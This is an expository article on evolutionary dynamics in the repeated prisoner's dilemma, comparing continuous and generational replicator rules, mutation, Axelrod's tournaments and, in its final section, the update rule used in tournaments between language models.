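The choice between totals and averages also affects comparisons between short and long matches. If w rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and C stays at 10, the gain in the first generation rises from 0.31 to 1.50 percentage points with totals, but only from 0.06 to 0.15 points with averages. Reciprocity does better in longer matches, which raises the gain in both cases. The gain rises further with totals because the payoffs also grow relative to the baseline.

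Pandit and colleagues interpret the baseline, measured in units of payoff, as the fitness of an individual that interacts with nobody. This interpretation helps in choosing between total and average payoffs. If each round of cooperation produces extra offspring, a longer match should count for more, so totals are appropriate. Averages suit a population whose members all play the same number of rounds in a lifetime, however they divide those rounds into matches.

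### Adding unconditional cooperators

Let c, d and t be the shares of always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat. Always-cooperate earns 30(1 − d), and tit-for-tat earns 9d more because it loses less to defectors. Tit-for-tat therefore gains on always-cooperate as long as there are any defectors. If there are none and nobody makes mistakes, the two earn the same, so every mixture of them is a rest point. These mixtures form one edge of the triangle of possible states.

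A few defectors who enter such a mixture earn about 50c + 14t, or 50 − 36t since c + t is almost 1. This is more than the cooperators' 30 if t is below 5/9. Above 5/9, tit-for-tat players are common enough that defectors earn less than cooperators and die out.

The population then returns to the line at a different point, because tit-for-tat gained while the defectors were present. If the cooperators are 70 per cent tit-for-tat and defectors enter at 1 per cent, the population ends up with about 70.4 per cent tit-for-tat under either rule. Such a state is stable, since a small disturbance leads only to a small change, but it isn't asymptotically stable.

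Below 5/9, defectors spread, but this does not necessarily end cooperation. The next table shows how the population changes under the replicator map with C = 0 when only a fifth of the cooperators initially play tit-for-tat.

| Generation | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.2% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| 15 | 13.4% | 72.1% | 14.5% |
| 18 | 1.8% | 81.8% | 16.4% |
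| 25 | 0.1% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 96.9% |

The defectors grow by exploiting unconditional cooperators, so they lose their main source of payoff once they have driven the cooperators out. Tit-for-tat's share is still well above 1/17 at that point, so it takes over. Under the replicator equation, the defectors in the same population also rise and collapse, but they peak at about 79 per cent.

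To find out when tit-for-tat recovers, consider the quantity

Q = (d + 2c)/t

Under the replicator equation, the difference Q − 16 changes at a rate of d times itself. Under the map, each generation multiplies it by 1 + d/(C + π), where π is tit-for-tat's average payoff. Both rules therefore move Q further from 16 in whichever direction it already lies, until either the defectors or the cooperators are gone. The boundary is Q = 16, and since the shares sum to 1, cooperation survives if

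t > (1 + c)/17

For cooperation to survive, the share of tit-for-tat players in the population must exceed 1/17 when there are no unconditional cooperators and 1/9 when there are almost no defectors. A few defectors who enter a cooperative population die out if more than 5/9 of the cooperators play tit-for-tat. They spread and then collapse if that fraction is between 1/9 and 5/9, and they take over permanently if it is below 1/9.

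The boundary is exactly the same under both rules because it is a straight line. Under the replicator equation, a population on the boundary moves along it. The map takes a straight step in the same direction, so the population stays on the line however long the step is.

### How drift opens the way for defectors

In a finite population without defectors, the mixture of always-cooperate and tit-for-tat drifts along the line of rest points. The expected share of tit-for-tat stays constant, so the probability that its actual share falls from t to a lower level a before always-cooperate dies out is about (1 − t)/(1 − a). A tit-for-tat share of 70 per cent has about a two-thirds chance of falling to 5/9 and a one-third chance of falling to 1/9. These probabilities hardly depend on population size.

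Defectors cannot directly invade a population of tit-for-tat players. Unconditional cooperators can accumulate there because they earn as much as everyone else, and once they are numerous enough, defectors who appear by mutation or migration can exploit them. García and van Veelen (2018) call this sequence an indirect invasion in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium in this game but not an ESS.

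The line of rest points also depends on tit-for-tat and always-cooperate earning exactly the same payoff. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes the line as structurally unstable, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to the equations would generally break it up. If something lowers tit-for-tat's payoff, such as the effort of keeping track of the partner's moves, a population without defectors moves steadily from tit-for-tat towards always-cooperate.

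In the ten-round game, such a cost eventually destroys cooperation. With a cost of 0.9 per match, all three strategies coexist at only one rest point, at about 37 per cent always-cooperate, 10 per cent always-defect and 53 per cent tit-for-tat. Populations near this point spiral away from it, and under the replicator equation almost every mixed population ends up consisting entirely of defectors. A smaller cost only slows the spiral. The map's straight steps push the population outwards a little faster.

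### Strict equilibria under both rules

In the three-strategy game, always-defect is the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that does better against itself than any other strategy does against it. A defector earns 10 against another defector, while tit-for-tat would earn 9 and always-cooperate nothing. Without always-cooperate, tit-for-tat is also a strict equilibrium.

*The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics* explains why a strict equilibrium should be stable. If nearly everyone uses the equilibrium strategy i and a small share uses any other strategy j, i earns more than j, so selection does not favour a change.

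- **Replicator equation:** the share of j changes at a rate of a_ji − a_ii times itself. This is negative because i is the better reply to i.
- **Replicator map:** each generation multiplies the share of j by (C + a_ji)/(C + a_ii). This is below 1 for the same reason, and it cannot be negative if no fitness is negative.

The share of every rare strategy therefore shrinks towards zero under both rules, and the map cannot overshoot because a share cannot be negative. A strict equilibrium is asymptotically stable for every C that leaves no fitness negative. The baseline C affects only the speed of convergence. When tit-for-tat players are rare among defectors, their share falls each generation to 90 per cent of its previous value if C = 0, and to 99.1 per cent if C = 100.

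Saburov similarly proves that, for a broad class of discrete-time replicator equations, every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

Timing therefore matters mainly for mixed equilibria, cycles and speed. It can also affect the boundaries between basins of attraction, the sets of starting states that lead to each outcome. With two strategies, a boundary is a single rest point, which both rules share. With three or more, it is usually a curve or a curved surface. A straight step takes a population off a curved boundary, so the map's boundary must lie elsewhere, and populations that start between the two boundaries end up in different states under the two rules. The gap narrows as C increases. The boundary between tit-for-tat and the defectors is an exception because it is straight.

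Strictness also depends on which strategies the modeller includes. A player who defects in the first round and then copies the partner earns 10 against always-defect, as much as always-defect earns against itself. Adding this strategy turns all-defect into one end of another line of rest points. García and van Veelen note that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no ESS when every possible strategy is allowed.

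### Axelrod's ecological tournament

The best-known calculation of this kind uses the 63 strategies from Axelrod's second computer tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod collected 62 programs and added one that moved at random. Every program played every other and a copy of itself in five games, which lasted 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds, with the payoffs used above. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score.

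Axelrod then asked what would happen if people kept submitting programs to further rounds, choosing the successful ones more often. He needed no new games, because the tournament had already produced a matrix of each program's score against every other program. All programs started with equal shares. In each generation, he made a program's next share proportional to its current share times its average score against the current mix, which is the replicator map with C = 0.

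The eleven lowest-ranking programs had shrunk to half their initial size by the fifth generation. By the fiftieth, the bottom third of programs had almost disappeared, most of the middle third had begun to shrink, and the top third was still growing. Tit-for-tat led throughout, and after 1,000 generations it was still growing faster than any other program.

The program Harrington shows why the original ranking was not enough to predict the result. It was the only program in the top fifteen that ever defected first, and it scored well by exploiting weaker programs. Its share grew for about 200 generations. By then the programs it exploited were dying out, and by generation 1,000 Harrington was extinct too, much like the defectors in the three-strategy example.

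Axelrod calls this an ecological analysis rather than an evolutionary one because no new programs can appear. It has the same kind of rest points as the smaller game. Once only programs that never defect first survive, each earns 3 points per round against every other, and selection stops. The final shares therefore depend on how well each program did while defectors and the programs they exploited were still present. They are not evidence that tit-for-tat is better than the other cooperative programs that survived.

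Discrete generations probably made little difference to the outcome. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the surviving program code and found average scores per round of 2.878 for tit-for-tat, 2.861 for the runner-up and 2.743 for the program in fifteenth place. At those scores, tit-for-tat's population grows in the first generation by only 0.6 per cent relative to the runner-up's and by 5 per cent relative to the fifteenth-place program's. With steps this small, the replicator equation should give almost the same curves.

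The zero point of the payoffs matters more. If every payoff were one point higher, tit-for-tat's first-generation gain on the fifteenth program would fall from 4.9 to 3.6 per cent. Axelrod says in a note that this is the only calculation in the book where such a shift would matter.

The matrix is also uncertain, because some programs made random choices and Axelrod ran only five games for each pair. Knight and colleagues repeated the whole tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repetitions and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. The program that had originally come second fell to twelfth place. Knight and colleagues had corrected an error in its code that could carry a variable over from one match to the next. They could not tell whether the error had affected the original tournament.

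They also added strategies from a modern library and found that the original field had especially favoured tit-for-tat. Axelrod followed one path of the replicator map from one starting state, and a different set of programs would have given a different matrix. He did test other mixes of the same programs, giving extra weight to different types of opponent, and tit-for-tat came first in five of these six tournaments and second in the other.

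### When partners can start again

Tit-for-tat can punish a defector only if the two stay together. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies a game in which the relationship restarts whenever the partners' moves differ. A strategy is a sequence of m moves, the last of which repeats forever. Two players who both use the sequence defect, cooperate, cooperate, … each earn 1, 3, 3, …. If one of them defects in the second round instead, both return to the first move, so the defector earns 1, 5, 1, 5, … and the other player earns 1, 0, 1, 0, …. A discount factor γ reduces the value of later rounds and plays the same role as w.

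Immediate cooperation can't be stable here, because a cheat can defect, restart and find the partner cooperating again. The only deterrent is a costly beginning. Cheating on a cooperating partner gains T − R once, and each round of mutual defection after the restart costs R − P compared with continued cooperation. When γ is close to 1, a sequence that ends in cooperation is therefore stable exactly when it begins with more than

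(T − R)/(R − P)

defections. Russell and colleagues call this beginning the hazing period. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the ratio is 1. One defection would only cancel the gain from cheating, so a stable sequence needs at least two. The moves between the hazing period and the final cooperation can be anything.

Always-defect is stable as well. With m = 3, the only stable sequences are always-defect and defect-defect-cooperate. With m = 7, 17 of the 128 sequences are stable.

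To see which of them a population reaches, Russell and colleagues compare always-defect with the last-step cooperator, which defects m − 1 times and then cooperates. Every other sequence cooperates at some earlier point, and both of these strategies exploit it there in the same way and earn the same from it. The difference between their payoffs therefore depends only on how common the two of them are. Always-defect gains on the last-step cooperator if its share is more than φ times as large, where

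φ = [(R − P)(γ + γ² + … + γ^(m−1)) − (T − R)] / P

For m = 3 and γ = 0.9, φ is 2 × 1.71 − 2 = 1.42. With these payoffs and m = 3, this is the exact boundary between the two basins. If all population states are equally likely starting points, 1/(1 + φ) of them, or 41 per cent, lead to universal defection.

For longer sequences, 1/(1 + φ) is only an upper limit on the size of the defectors' basin, because a population below the boundary cannot reach universal defection and one above it may also avoid it. The limit falls as sequences get longer. It is about 1/11 for m = 7 and γ close to 1, and Russell and colleagues prove that it goes to zero as m grows and γ approaches 1.

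They describe this as pure defection leaving the population, which is too strong. Always-defect remains a strict equilibrium for every m, so a population almost entirely of defectors stays that way. But the fraction of randomly chosen starting states that lead to such a population shrinks, and a random state with 128 strategies seldom contains a large majority of any one of them.

The most profitable stable sequence has the shortest possible hazing period, followed by uninterrupted cooperation, but populations seldom reach it. Russell and colleagues simulated 100,000 random starts and found that for m = 7 the largest basins belonged to sequences with longer hazing periods. The basin of the most profitable sequence shrank as m increased. Every other stable sequence defects at some point where the most profitable one cooperates, and so exploits it when they meet.

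Accidental restarts also make cooperation harder. Suppose a relationship restarts with probability ε in each round even though the partners' moves agree. Cooperation can then be stable only if ε is below (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2 for these payoffs, and the limit on the defectors' basin no longer falls to zero. For ε = 0.1, with very long sequences and γ close to 1, φ approaches 16. The ten-round game with tit-for-tat has the same ratio of defectors to reciprocators at its threshold, where tit-for-tat players make up 1/17 of the population. The two formulas coincide when S = 0, because in both cases the one-time gain from cheating has to outweigh the cooperation the cheat can expect to lose.

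Russell and colleagues use only the replicator equation, but several of their results also hold for fitness-proportional selection. Because the stable sequences are strict equilibria and no payoff is negative, these sequences are asymptotically stable under the map for every C. The boundary φ is also exactly the same. In each generation, the map multiplies the ratio of defectors to last-step cooperators by the ratio of their fitnesses, which is above 1 on one side of φ and below 1 on the other. The upper limit on the defectors' basin, its fall to zero and the exact result for m = 3 therefore also hold for separate generations.

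The simulated basin sizes do not carry over in the same way. With more than two stable sequences, some boundaries are curved, and their position under the map depends on C. The preference for long hazing periods may well remain, since it comes from the payoffs rather than the timing, but nobody has measured the basins when generations are separate. Russell and colleagues add that chance could change the basin sizes in a finite population.

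## What happens when new strategies keep appearing?

When mutation keeps introducing strategies, a population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma often doesn't reach a lasting equilibrium. It may cycle between cooperation and defection, or spend most of its time near one state and occasionally leave it. The state it spends most time near depends on the population size, the mutation rate and the strategies that mutation can produce. Neither the replicator equation nor fitness-proportional selection can introduce a new strategy, so a model using either one must add mutation separately.

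### The replicator-mutator equation

Let Q_ji be the probability that a parent with strategy j has a child with strategy i. The replicator-mutator equation is

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j f_j Q_ji − x_i f̄

The sum counts all births of type i, whatever the parent's strategy. If children always copy their parents, the equation reduces to the replicator equation. The generational counterpart describes a roulette wheel that picks parents and a mutation step that then alters some of the copies:

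x_i′ = Σ_j x_j f_j Q_ji / f̄

Subtracting x_i from both sides gives the right-hand side of the continuous equation divided by f̄. One generation is therefore still an Euler step of length 1/f̄, and both rules have the same rest points if they use the same fitnesses.

When offspring can mutate, the baseline fitness C no longer drops out of the continuous equation, because each birth carries a risk of mutation and a larger baseline means more births for the same differences in payoff. If 1 per cent of offspring in Hawk-Dove switch type, the rest point moves from 58.3 per cent Hawks to 58.0 per cent with C = 26, but to 55.6 per cent with C = 350. A modeller who raises C to approach continuous time therefore has to lower the mutation rate in proportion, or mutation will outweigh selection.

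Crossover does not fit into Q, because a child then depends on two parents. If s_j = x_j f_j / f̄ is the share of strategy j among the chosen parents, and R_jk,i is the probability that parents j and k have a child with strategy i, the expected next share is

x_i′ = Σ_j Σ_k s_j s_k R_jk,i

Crossover alone cannot restore variety to a uniform population.

### What mutation does to convergence

If every strategy can mutate into every other, no strategy stays absent, and a population of only one type is no longer a rest point. When mutation is rare, most rest points move only slightly and remain as stable or unstable as before, but lines of rest points are an exception. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2011), in *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics*, cite earlier work showing that mutation generally replaces such lines with isolated, asymptotically stable points. They add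 that a strictly dominated strategy can determine where on the line such a point lies, even though the strategy's share goes to zero as the mutation rate does.

Always-defect has a similar effect on the line of mixtures of always-cooperate and tit-for-tat. In the ten-round game, suppose each strategy mutates into each of the other two with the same tiny probability. Mutation then supplies a trickle of defectors, who give tit-for-tat a small advantage over always-cooperate, while mutation between the two cooperative strategies pulls their shares together. If t is the share of tit-for-tat, the two forces balance when

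9/(36t − 20) = t/(1 − t) − (1 − t)/t

The only solution with more than 5/9 tit-for-tat, the level needed to keep defectors out, is about 69 per cent. In an infinite population this state is stable under both rules, whatever the value of C. The mutation rate cancels out of the condition, so the population reaches this point even when mutation is extremely rare, but it takes longer.

Mutation can also create limit cycles, which the replicator equation cannot have with three strategies. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* studies always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat in an infinitely repeated game, with a small cost for using tit-for-tat. Without mutation, any such cost lets defectors take over. One-way mutation between any two of the strategies can make the population cycle from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back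 to defection. For example, when 8 per cent of defectors' offspring become unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat costs 0.04 per round, defectors are nearly absent except during brief spikes.

Such cycles exist for arbitrarily small mutation rates if the cost is small enough. In several cases, though, a state near universal defection is also stable, and the starting shares of the strategies determine whether a population reaches that state or the cycle.

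In a finite population, mutation makes fixation temporary. If mutation can eventually turn any strategy into any other, the population keeps moving between states. The fraction of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed value that does not depend on where it started. The model's outcome is therefore this long-run distribution instead of a single final state.

### How neutral variants let invaders in

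Repeated games are especially sensitive to new strategies because a strategy specifies what to do after many histories that never occur. Two strategies can behave identically for thousands of generations and differ only when an unusual opponent appears. Every pure strategy is therefore vulnerable, by the following argument.

1. Suppose everyone uses strategy E. Two E players always produce the same sequence of moves.
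2. A variant V makes the same moves in that sequence but reacts differently if the partner departs from it. V earns exactly as much as E, so selection does not remove it.
3. A third strategy, U, makes the departure and then rewards V's reaction more than E's. Because E's reaction is fixed in advance, it is possible to design such a U.
4. Once U is present, V earns more than E and spreads.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) established the result stated in their title, *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. According to Brembs's (1996) review, *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, the result holds when w, the probability of another round, exceeds the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 1/3, which corresponds to an average of one and a half rounds.

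In the review's example, E is tit-for-tat and V is tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. U is suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. In the ten-round game, tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat take turns exploiting each other, and tit-for-tat earns 23.7 points. Tit-for-two-tats earns 27 against the same opponent because it ignores the opening defection, so both players cooperate from the second round on. A few suspicious players, maintained by mutation, are therefore enough to favour tit-for-two-tats over tit-for-tat.

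The spread of tit-for-two-tats then helps suspicious tit-for-tat, which earns 32 against it but only 26.3 against tit-for-tat. The cooperators earn 30 from each other. Suspicious tit-for-tat can therefore invade once tit-for-two-tats makes up about 65 per cent of the population, although it could not have invaded a population of only tit-for-tat.

*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that, if w is large enough, every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be left in this second way, in which a neutral variant drifts in and gives another newcomer an advantage. For example, defectors can take over a tit-for-tat population after unconditional cooperators have accumulated in it.

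A population can also move away from defection. Suspicious tit-for-tat is neutral among unconditional defectors, so it can spread by drift. If it reaches about 10 per cent of the population in the ten-round game, a strategy that cooperates twice and then copies its partner can invade. The newcomer loses almost two points against each unconditional defector but gains seventeen against each suspicious player. *In and Out of Equilibrium*, an earlier version of the proof, notes that such paths generally exist in both directions but could be rare compared with the number of possible strategies. The theorem therefore rules out permanent stability but does not predict how long an equilibrium will last.

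Mistakes weaken the argument because they make every sequence of moves possible. If players sometimes make the wrong move, two E players occasionally depart from their usual sequence, and E and V no longer earn the same. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Always-defect meets this condition, since nothing a player does makes an unconditional defector cooperate. Tit-for-tat does not, because retaliating after a partner's accidental defection starts a series of alternating defections that earns the player 26.3 points in the ten-round game, whereas forgiving the partner would earn 30.

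*In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) finds that when complicated strategies carry a small payoff penalty, always-defect is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. But if the penalty is small enough, a finite population can still move away from full defection through almost neutral variants.

### What the main simulations did

Simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma differ in how they select parents and in how they introduce strategies. The table compares five of them.

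| Simulation | Population | Strategies | Selection | New strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, 1987 | 20 | Strings of 70 moves | Matings by distance from the average | Mutation and crossover |
| Reactive strategies, 1992 | Infinite, with a cut-off | 100 pairs of probabilities | Replicator map | None |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, 1993 | Infinite, with a cut-off | Four probabilities | Replicator map | One random mutant per 100 generations on average |
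| Sixteen strategies, 1993 | Infinite | All 16 one-round rules, with errors | Replicator map | A trickle of all 16 |
| Automata, 2018 | 512 or 1,024 | Machines of unlimited size | Roulette wheel | Mutation at a rate of 0.0001 |

The genetic algorithm comes from *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987). It represented each strategy as one of the 64-move strings described earlier, plus six symbols for the imaginary moves before the match. Each string underwent an average of one crossover and half a mutation per generation. In the main experiment, the strategies played 151-round matches against eight fixed opponents chosen to represent the second tournament. After 50 generations, the typical evolved strategy scored as well as tit-for-tat and made the same choice 95 per cent of the time.

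In 11 of the 40 runs, the median member did substantially better than tit-for-tat, scoring at least 450 compared with 428. These strategies defected first, used the reply to identify opponents they could exploit, and established cooperation with most of the others. Without crossover, the median member did this well in only 5 of 40 runs. But the opponents could not evolve or die out, so the algorithm was solving an optimisation problem. Axelrod points out that these strategies would destroy the basis of their own success in a population where the opponents they exploited became rarer.

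Axelrod therefore ran ten more simulations in which the 20 members played one another. Cooperation fell at first because few players reciprocated, then recovered after ten or twenty generations as reciprocating strategies spread. The 50-generation runs were too short to show whether cooperation would last.

García and van Veelen describe Axelrod's selection rule as a standard roulette wheel, but Axelrod's own account differs. An average member received one mating, a member one standard deviation above average received two, and a member one standard deviation below received none. If intermediate scores follow a straight line, the number of matings is

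1 + (score − average)/(standard deviation)

This amounts to fitness-proportional selection in which the program resets the baseline every generation so that average fitness equals the standard deviation. Selection therefore stays strong even when scores are nearly equal. In Hawk-Dove, the rule would turn a population just below 7/12 Hawks into all Hawks in one generation. Axelrod's results show what evolution with strong, rescaled selection can find, but they are weaker evidence about the replicator map.

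The next three simulations in the table are by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. They calculated shares directly from the expected effect of fitness-proportional selection instead of sampling at random, so there was no drift. The 1992 simulation also had no mutation. As Brembs describes it, each strategy had one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected. Nowak and Sigmund drew 99 strategies at random and added one close to tit-for-tat. Strategies close to always-defect spread first, but they ran out of strategies to exploit, and the one close to tit-for-tat took over. It then lost to generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection about one time in three and so recovers from mistakes.

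The second simulation, reported in Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), let strategies respond to both players' previous moves. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The rule also exploits unconditional cooperators, which prevents them from accumulating. Strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than 80 per cent of the 40 runs.

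Strict win-stay, lose-shift is only just viable with Axelrod's payoffs. An unconditional defector alternates between earning 5 and 1 against it, averaging 3, the same as two win-stay, lose-shift players earn from each other. In one run that Brembs reproduces, the winning strategy cooperated after mutual defection with a probability of about 0.95 instead of 1. This lowers a defector's average to 2.94, which lets the strategy resist defectors.

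In the third simulation, Nowak and Sigmund gave every strategy a tiny extra share each generation and then renormalised. The population oscillated, sometimes chaotically. Tit-for-tat gave way to more generous strategies, then exploiters, then unconditional defectors and grim trigger, before tit-for-tat returned. At a high error rate, the oscillations ended and defectors prevailed. Chaos can also arise without separate generations, in the continuous-time replicator-mutator equation with only four strategies: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift.

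Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulation included mistakes and let strategies evolve longer memories, up to five rounds. It ran for up to 90,000 generations and also produced cycles of cooperation and defection. Its selection step used the constant-step formula, which adds a fixed multiple of each strategy's payoff advantage, so it was not strictly fitness-proportional.

García and van Veelen's 2018 simulation used a true roulette wheel, with slices exactly proportional to payoff and no added baseline. Each strategy was a finite automaton, a machine whose current state determines its move and whose next state depends on the partner's move. Mutation could add or delete a state, change a move or redirect a transition, so any automaton could eventually evolve into any other. Each member played one random partner per generation for an average of four rounds, with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S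 = 0. Populations that started with every member defecting moved repeatedly between defection and cooperation. García and van Veelen conclude that greater cognitive sophistication cannot prevent these cycles, and that how mutation explores the strategies matters more for the level of cooperation.

They chose roulette-wheel selection over the Moran process because it is faster to simulate, and they say the two differ only in speed. But the probability that a new strategy takes over the population also differs, so the two processes may spend different amounts of time at each equilibrium.

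### When the models favour different strategies

In a finite population with rare mutation, tit-for-tat can be the most common strategy even though always-defect is the only strict equilibrium. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found this in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, which models a population with always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat. The population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Its time average could be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat, despite that strategy's small complexity cost.

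When mutations are rare enough, each newcomer either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population is then nearly always uniform, with occasional jumps from one strategy to another. The long-run distribution can be calculated from just the probability that a lone newcomer takes over. The following values are for the ten-round game without a complexity cost, in a Moran population of 100 with total payoffs and C = 0.

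| Resident strategy | Newcomer | Probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | 4.2% |
| Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate | 1% |
| Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | 1% |
| Always-cooperate | Always-defect | 41% |

The other two takeovers almost never happen. If both possible newcomers are equally likely, the population spends nearly 80 per cent of its time at tit-for-tat, 19 per cent at always-defect and 2 per cent at always-cooperate. Tit-for-tat lasts longest because only unconditional cooperators can replace it, and they succeed just once in 100 attempts because selection neither helps nor hinders them. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors takes over about four times as often, even though selection is against it at first.

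The replicator equation cannot reproduce this result because it leaves out the lucky births that a lone tit-for-tat mutant needs to pass the 1/17 threshold. In this example, tit-for-tat is more common than always-defect when its probability of taking over from defectors exceeds about 1/N, the same standard as in the one-third rule.

The advantage depends on population size. A larger population needs more lucky births to reach 1/17, and the probability of this falls exponentially with size, while the probability of a neutral takeover falls only as 1/N. With C = 0, always-defect becomes the more common strategy in populations above roughly 900, and a population of 2,000 spends about 95 per cent of its time at always-defect. Under the roulette wheel, which has half as much drift, this threshold is roughly half as large. Longer matches raise the threshold.

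Mistakes can also reverse the result. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, analyse an infinitely repeated game in which any move can be a mistake. Two tit-for-tat players then average only (R + S + T + P)/4 per round, or 2.25 with Axelrod's payoffs. Always-cooperate earns more and takes over a tit-for-tat population with a probability that does not approach zero as the population grows. The probability that tit-for-tat replaces always-defect shrinks exponentially with population size. With these three strategies, a large population therefore ends up spending almost all its time at always-defect.

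Adding win-stay, lose-shift changes the outcome again. Imhof and colleagues assume that cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. If the population can also contain always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, large populations concentrate on win-stay, lose-shift when b/c is above 2 and on always-defect when it is below 2. Tit-for-tat is always rare in the long run, but without it, b/c must exceed 3 for populations to concentrate on win-stay, lose-shift, and the threshold is higher if selection is strong.

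Tit-for-tat lowers the threshold because it can invade defectors and then give way to win-stay, lose-shift. Without this stepping stone, win-stay, lose-shift has to displace defectors directly. The average payoffs between the two are:

| | against win-stay, lose-shift | against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | b − c | −c/2 |
| Always-defect | b/2 | 0 |

Win-stay, lose-shift is the best reply to itself if b − c > b/2, or b/c > 2. To displace defectors directly under weak selection, it must also earn more than they do in a population split evenly between the two strategies, which requires b − c − c/2 > b/2, or b/c > 3.

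### Mutation rates, selection strength and updating

The strength of selection matters most when there is no such intermediate strategy. When win-stay, lose-shift competes only with always-defect, Imhof and colleagues find that the critical ratio b/c falls from about 3.6 under strong selection to 3 as the baseline grows and selection weakens. With all four strategies, the critical ratio is 2 at any strength of selection.

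These calculations assume that mutations are extremely rare, but in many simulations they are not. In García and van Veelen's population of 512, a neutral variant needs about 1,000 generations to take over by drift. At their mutation rate, about 50 other mutants appear in that time. Defectors can therefore invade before unconditional cooperators have completely replaced tit-for-tat. But a steady supply of defectors also gives tit-for-tat an advantage over unconditional cooperators, which slows the drift. More mutation can therefore either shorten or prolong cooperation.

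*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds that mutation promotes cooperation in the infinitely repeated game. The usual assumption of vanishing mutation rates would miss such an effect. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (2010), Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami let probabilities of cooperating evolve as genes. They found a transition between cooperation and defection that depended on the mutation rate, the length of memory and the replacement rate, which is the fraction of the population replaced at a time. The timing of updates can therefore affect which outcome evolves.

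Outcomes depend on which mutations are likely as well as on the overall mutation rate. Most finite-population models let every strategy mutate into every other with equal probability. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced this assumption with other plausible patterns and found less cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The way strategies are encoded may make always-cooperate a likely or an unlikely mutant of tit-for-tat, which changes how often a population has the chance to leave tit-for-tat.

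Mutation can keep a population from settling even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where backward reasoning leads rational players to defect in every round. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) includes strategies that respond to unexpected cooperation in the first round. For a large range of parameters, the population does not settle at a stable rest point, even in the limit as the mutation rate approaches zero. Setting the mutation rate to exactly zero can therefore give a different prediction from making it extremely small.

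## Does the update rule change the results of tournaments between language models?

In a tournament between language models, the update rule can change which strategies die out, which coexist and what their final shares are. Different rules should give the same result when one strategy earns much more than the others, or when nearly all players already use a strategy that is the only best reply to itself.

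A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and explain its choices. In several recent studies, such models play repeated games, either choosing each move or writing a strategy in advance as a program. An evolutionary rule then uses the payoffs to set how many copies of each model or strategy appear in the next generation. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so findings about how a particular model plays are mainly of historical interest.

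### Squared fitness and rounding

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six of them started with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and two copies each of one OpenAI model and one Google model. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the basic version, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the advanced one. After each round, a match ended with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 per cent. A tournament had five phases, in which every agent played every other, with an update after each of the first four:

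1. Calculate each strategy's fitness, which is its average score per move.
2. Divide it by the average fitness of all the strategies present. This average is unweighted, so a strategy with one copy counts as much as a strategy with ten.
3. Square the result, multiply it by the strategy's number of copies and round to the nearest whole number.
4. If there are now too many agents, remove them one by one from the lowest-scoring strategy that still has any. If there are too few, add copies of the highest-scoring strategy.

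Squaring roughly doubles the effect of a small payoff difference, but rounding can cancel that effect. The next table shows how far a strategy's fitness must be from the average for its number of copies to change, before the size correction in step 4.

| Copies | Loses a copy if relative fitness is below | Gains a copy if relative fitness is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.12 |
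| 4 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

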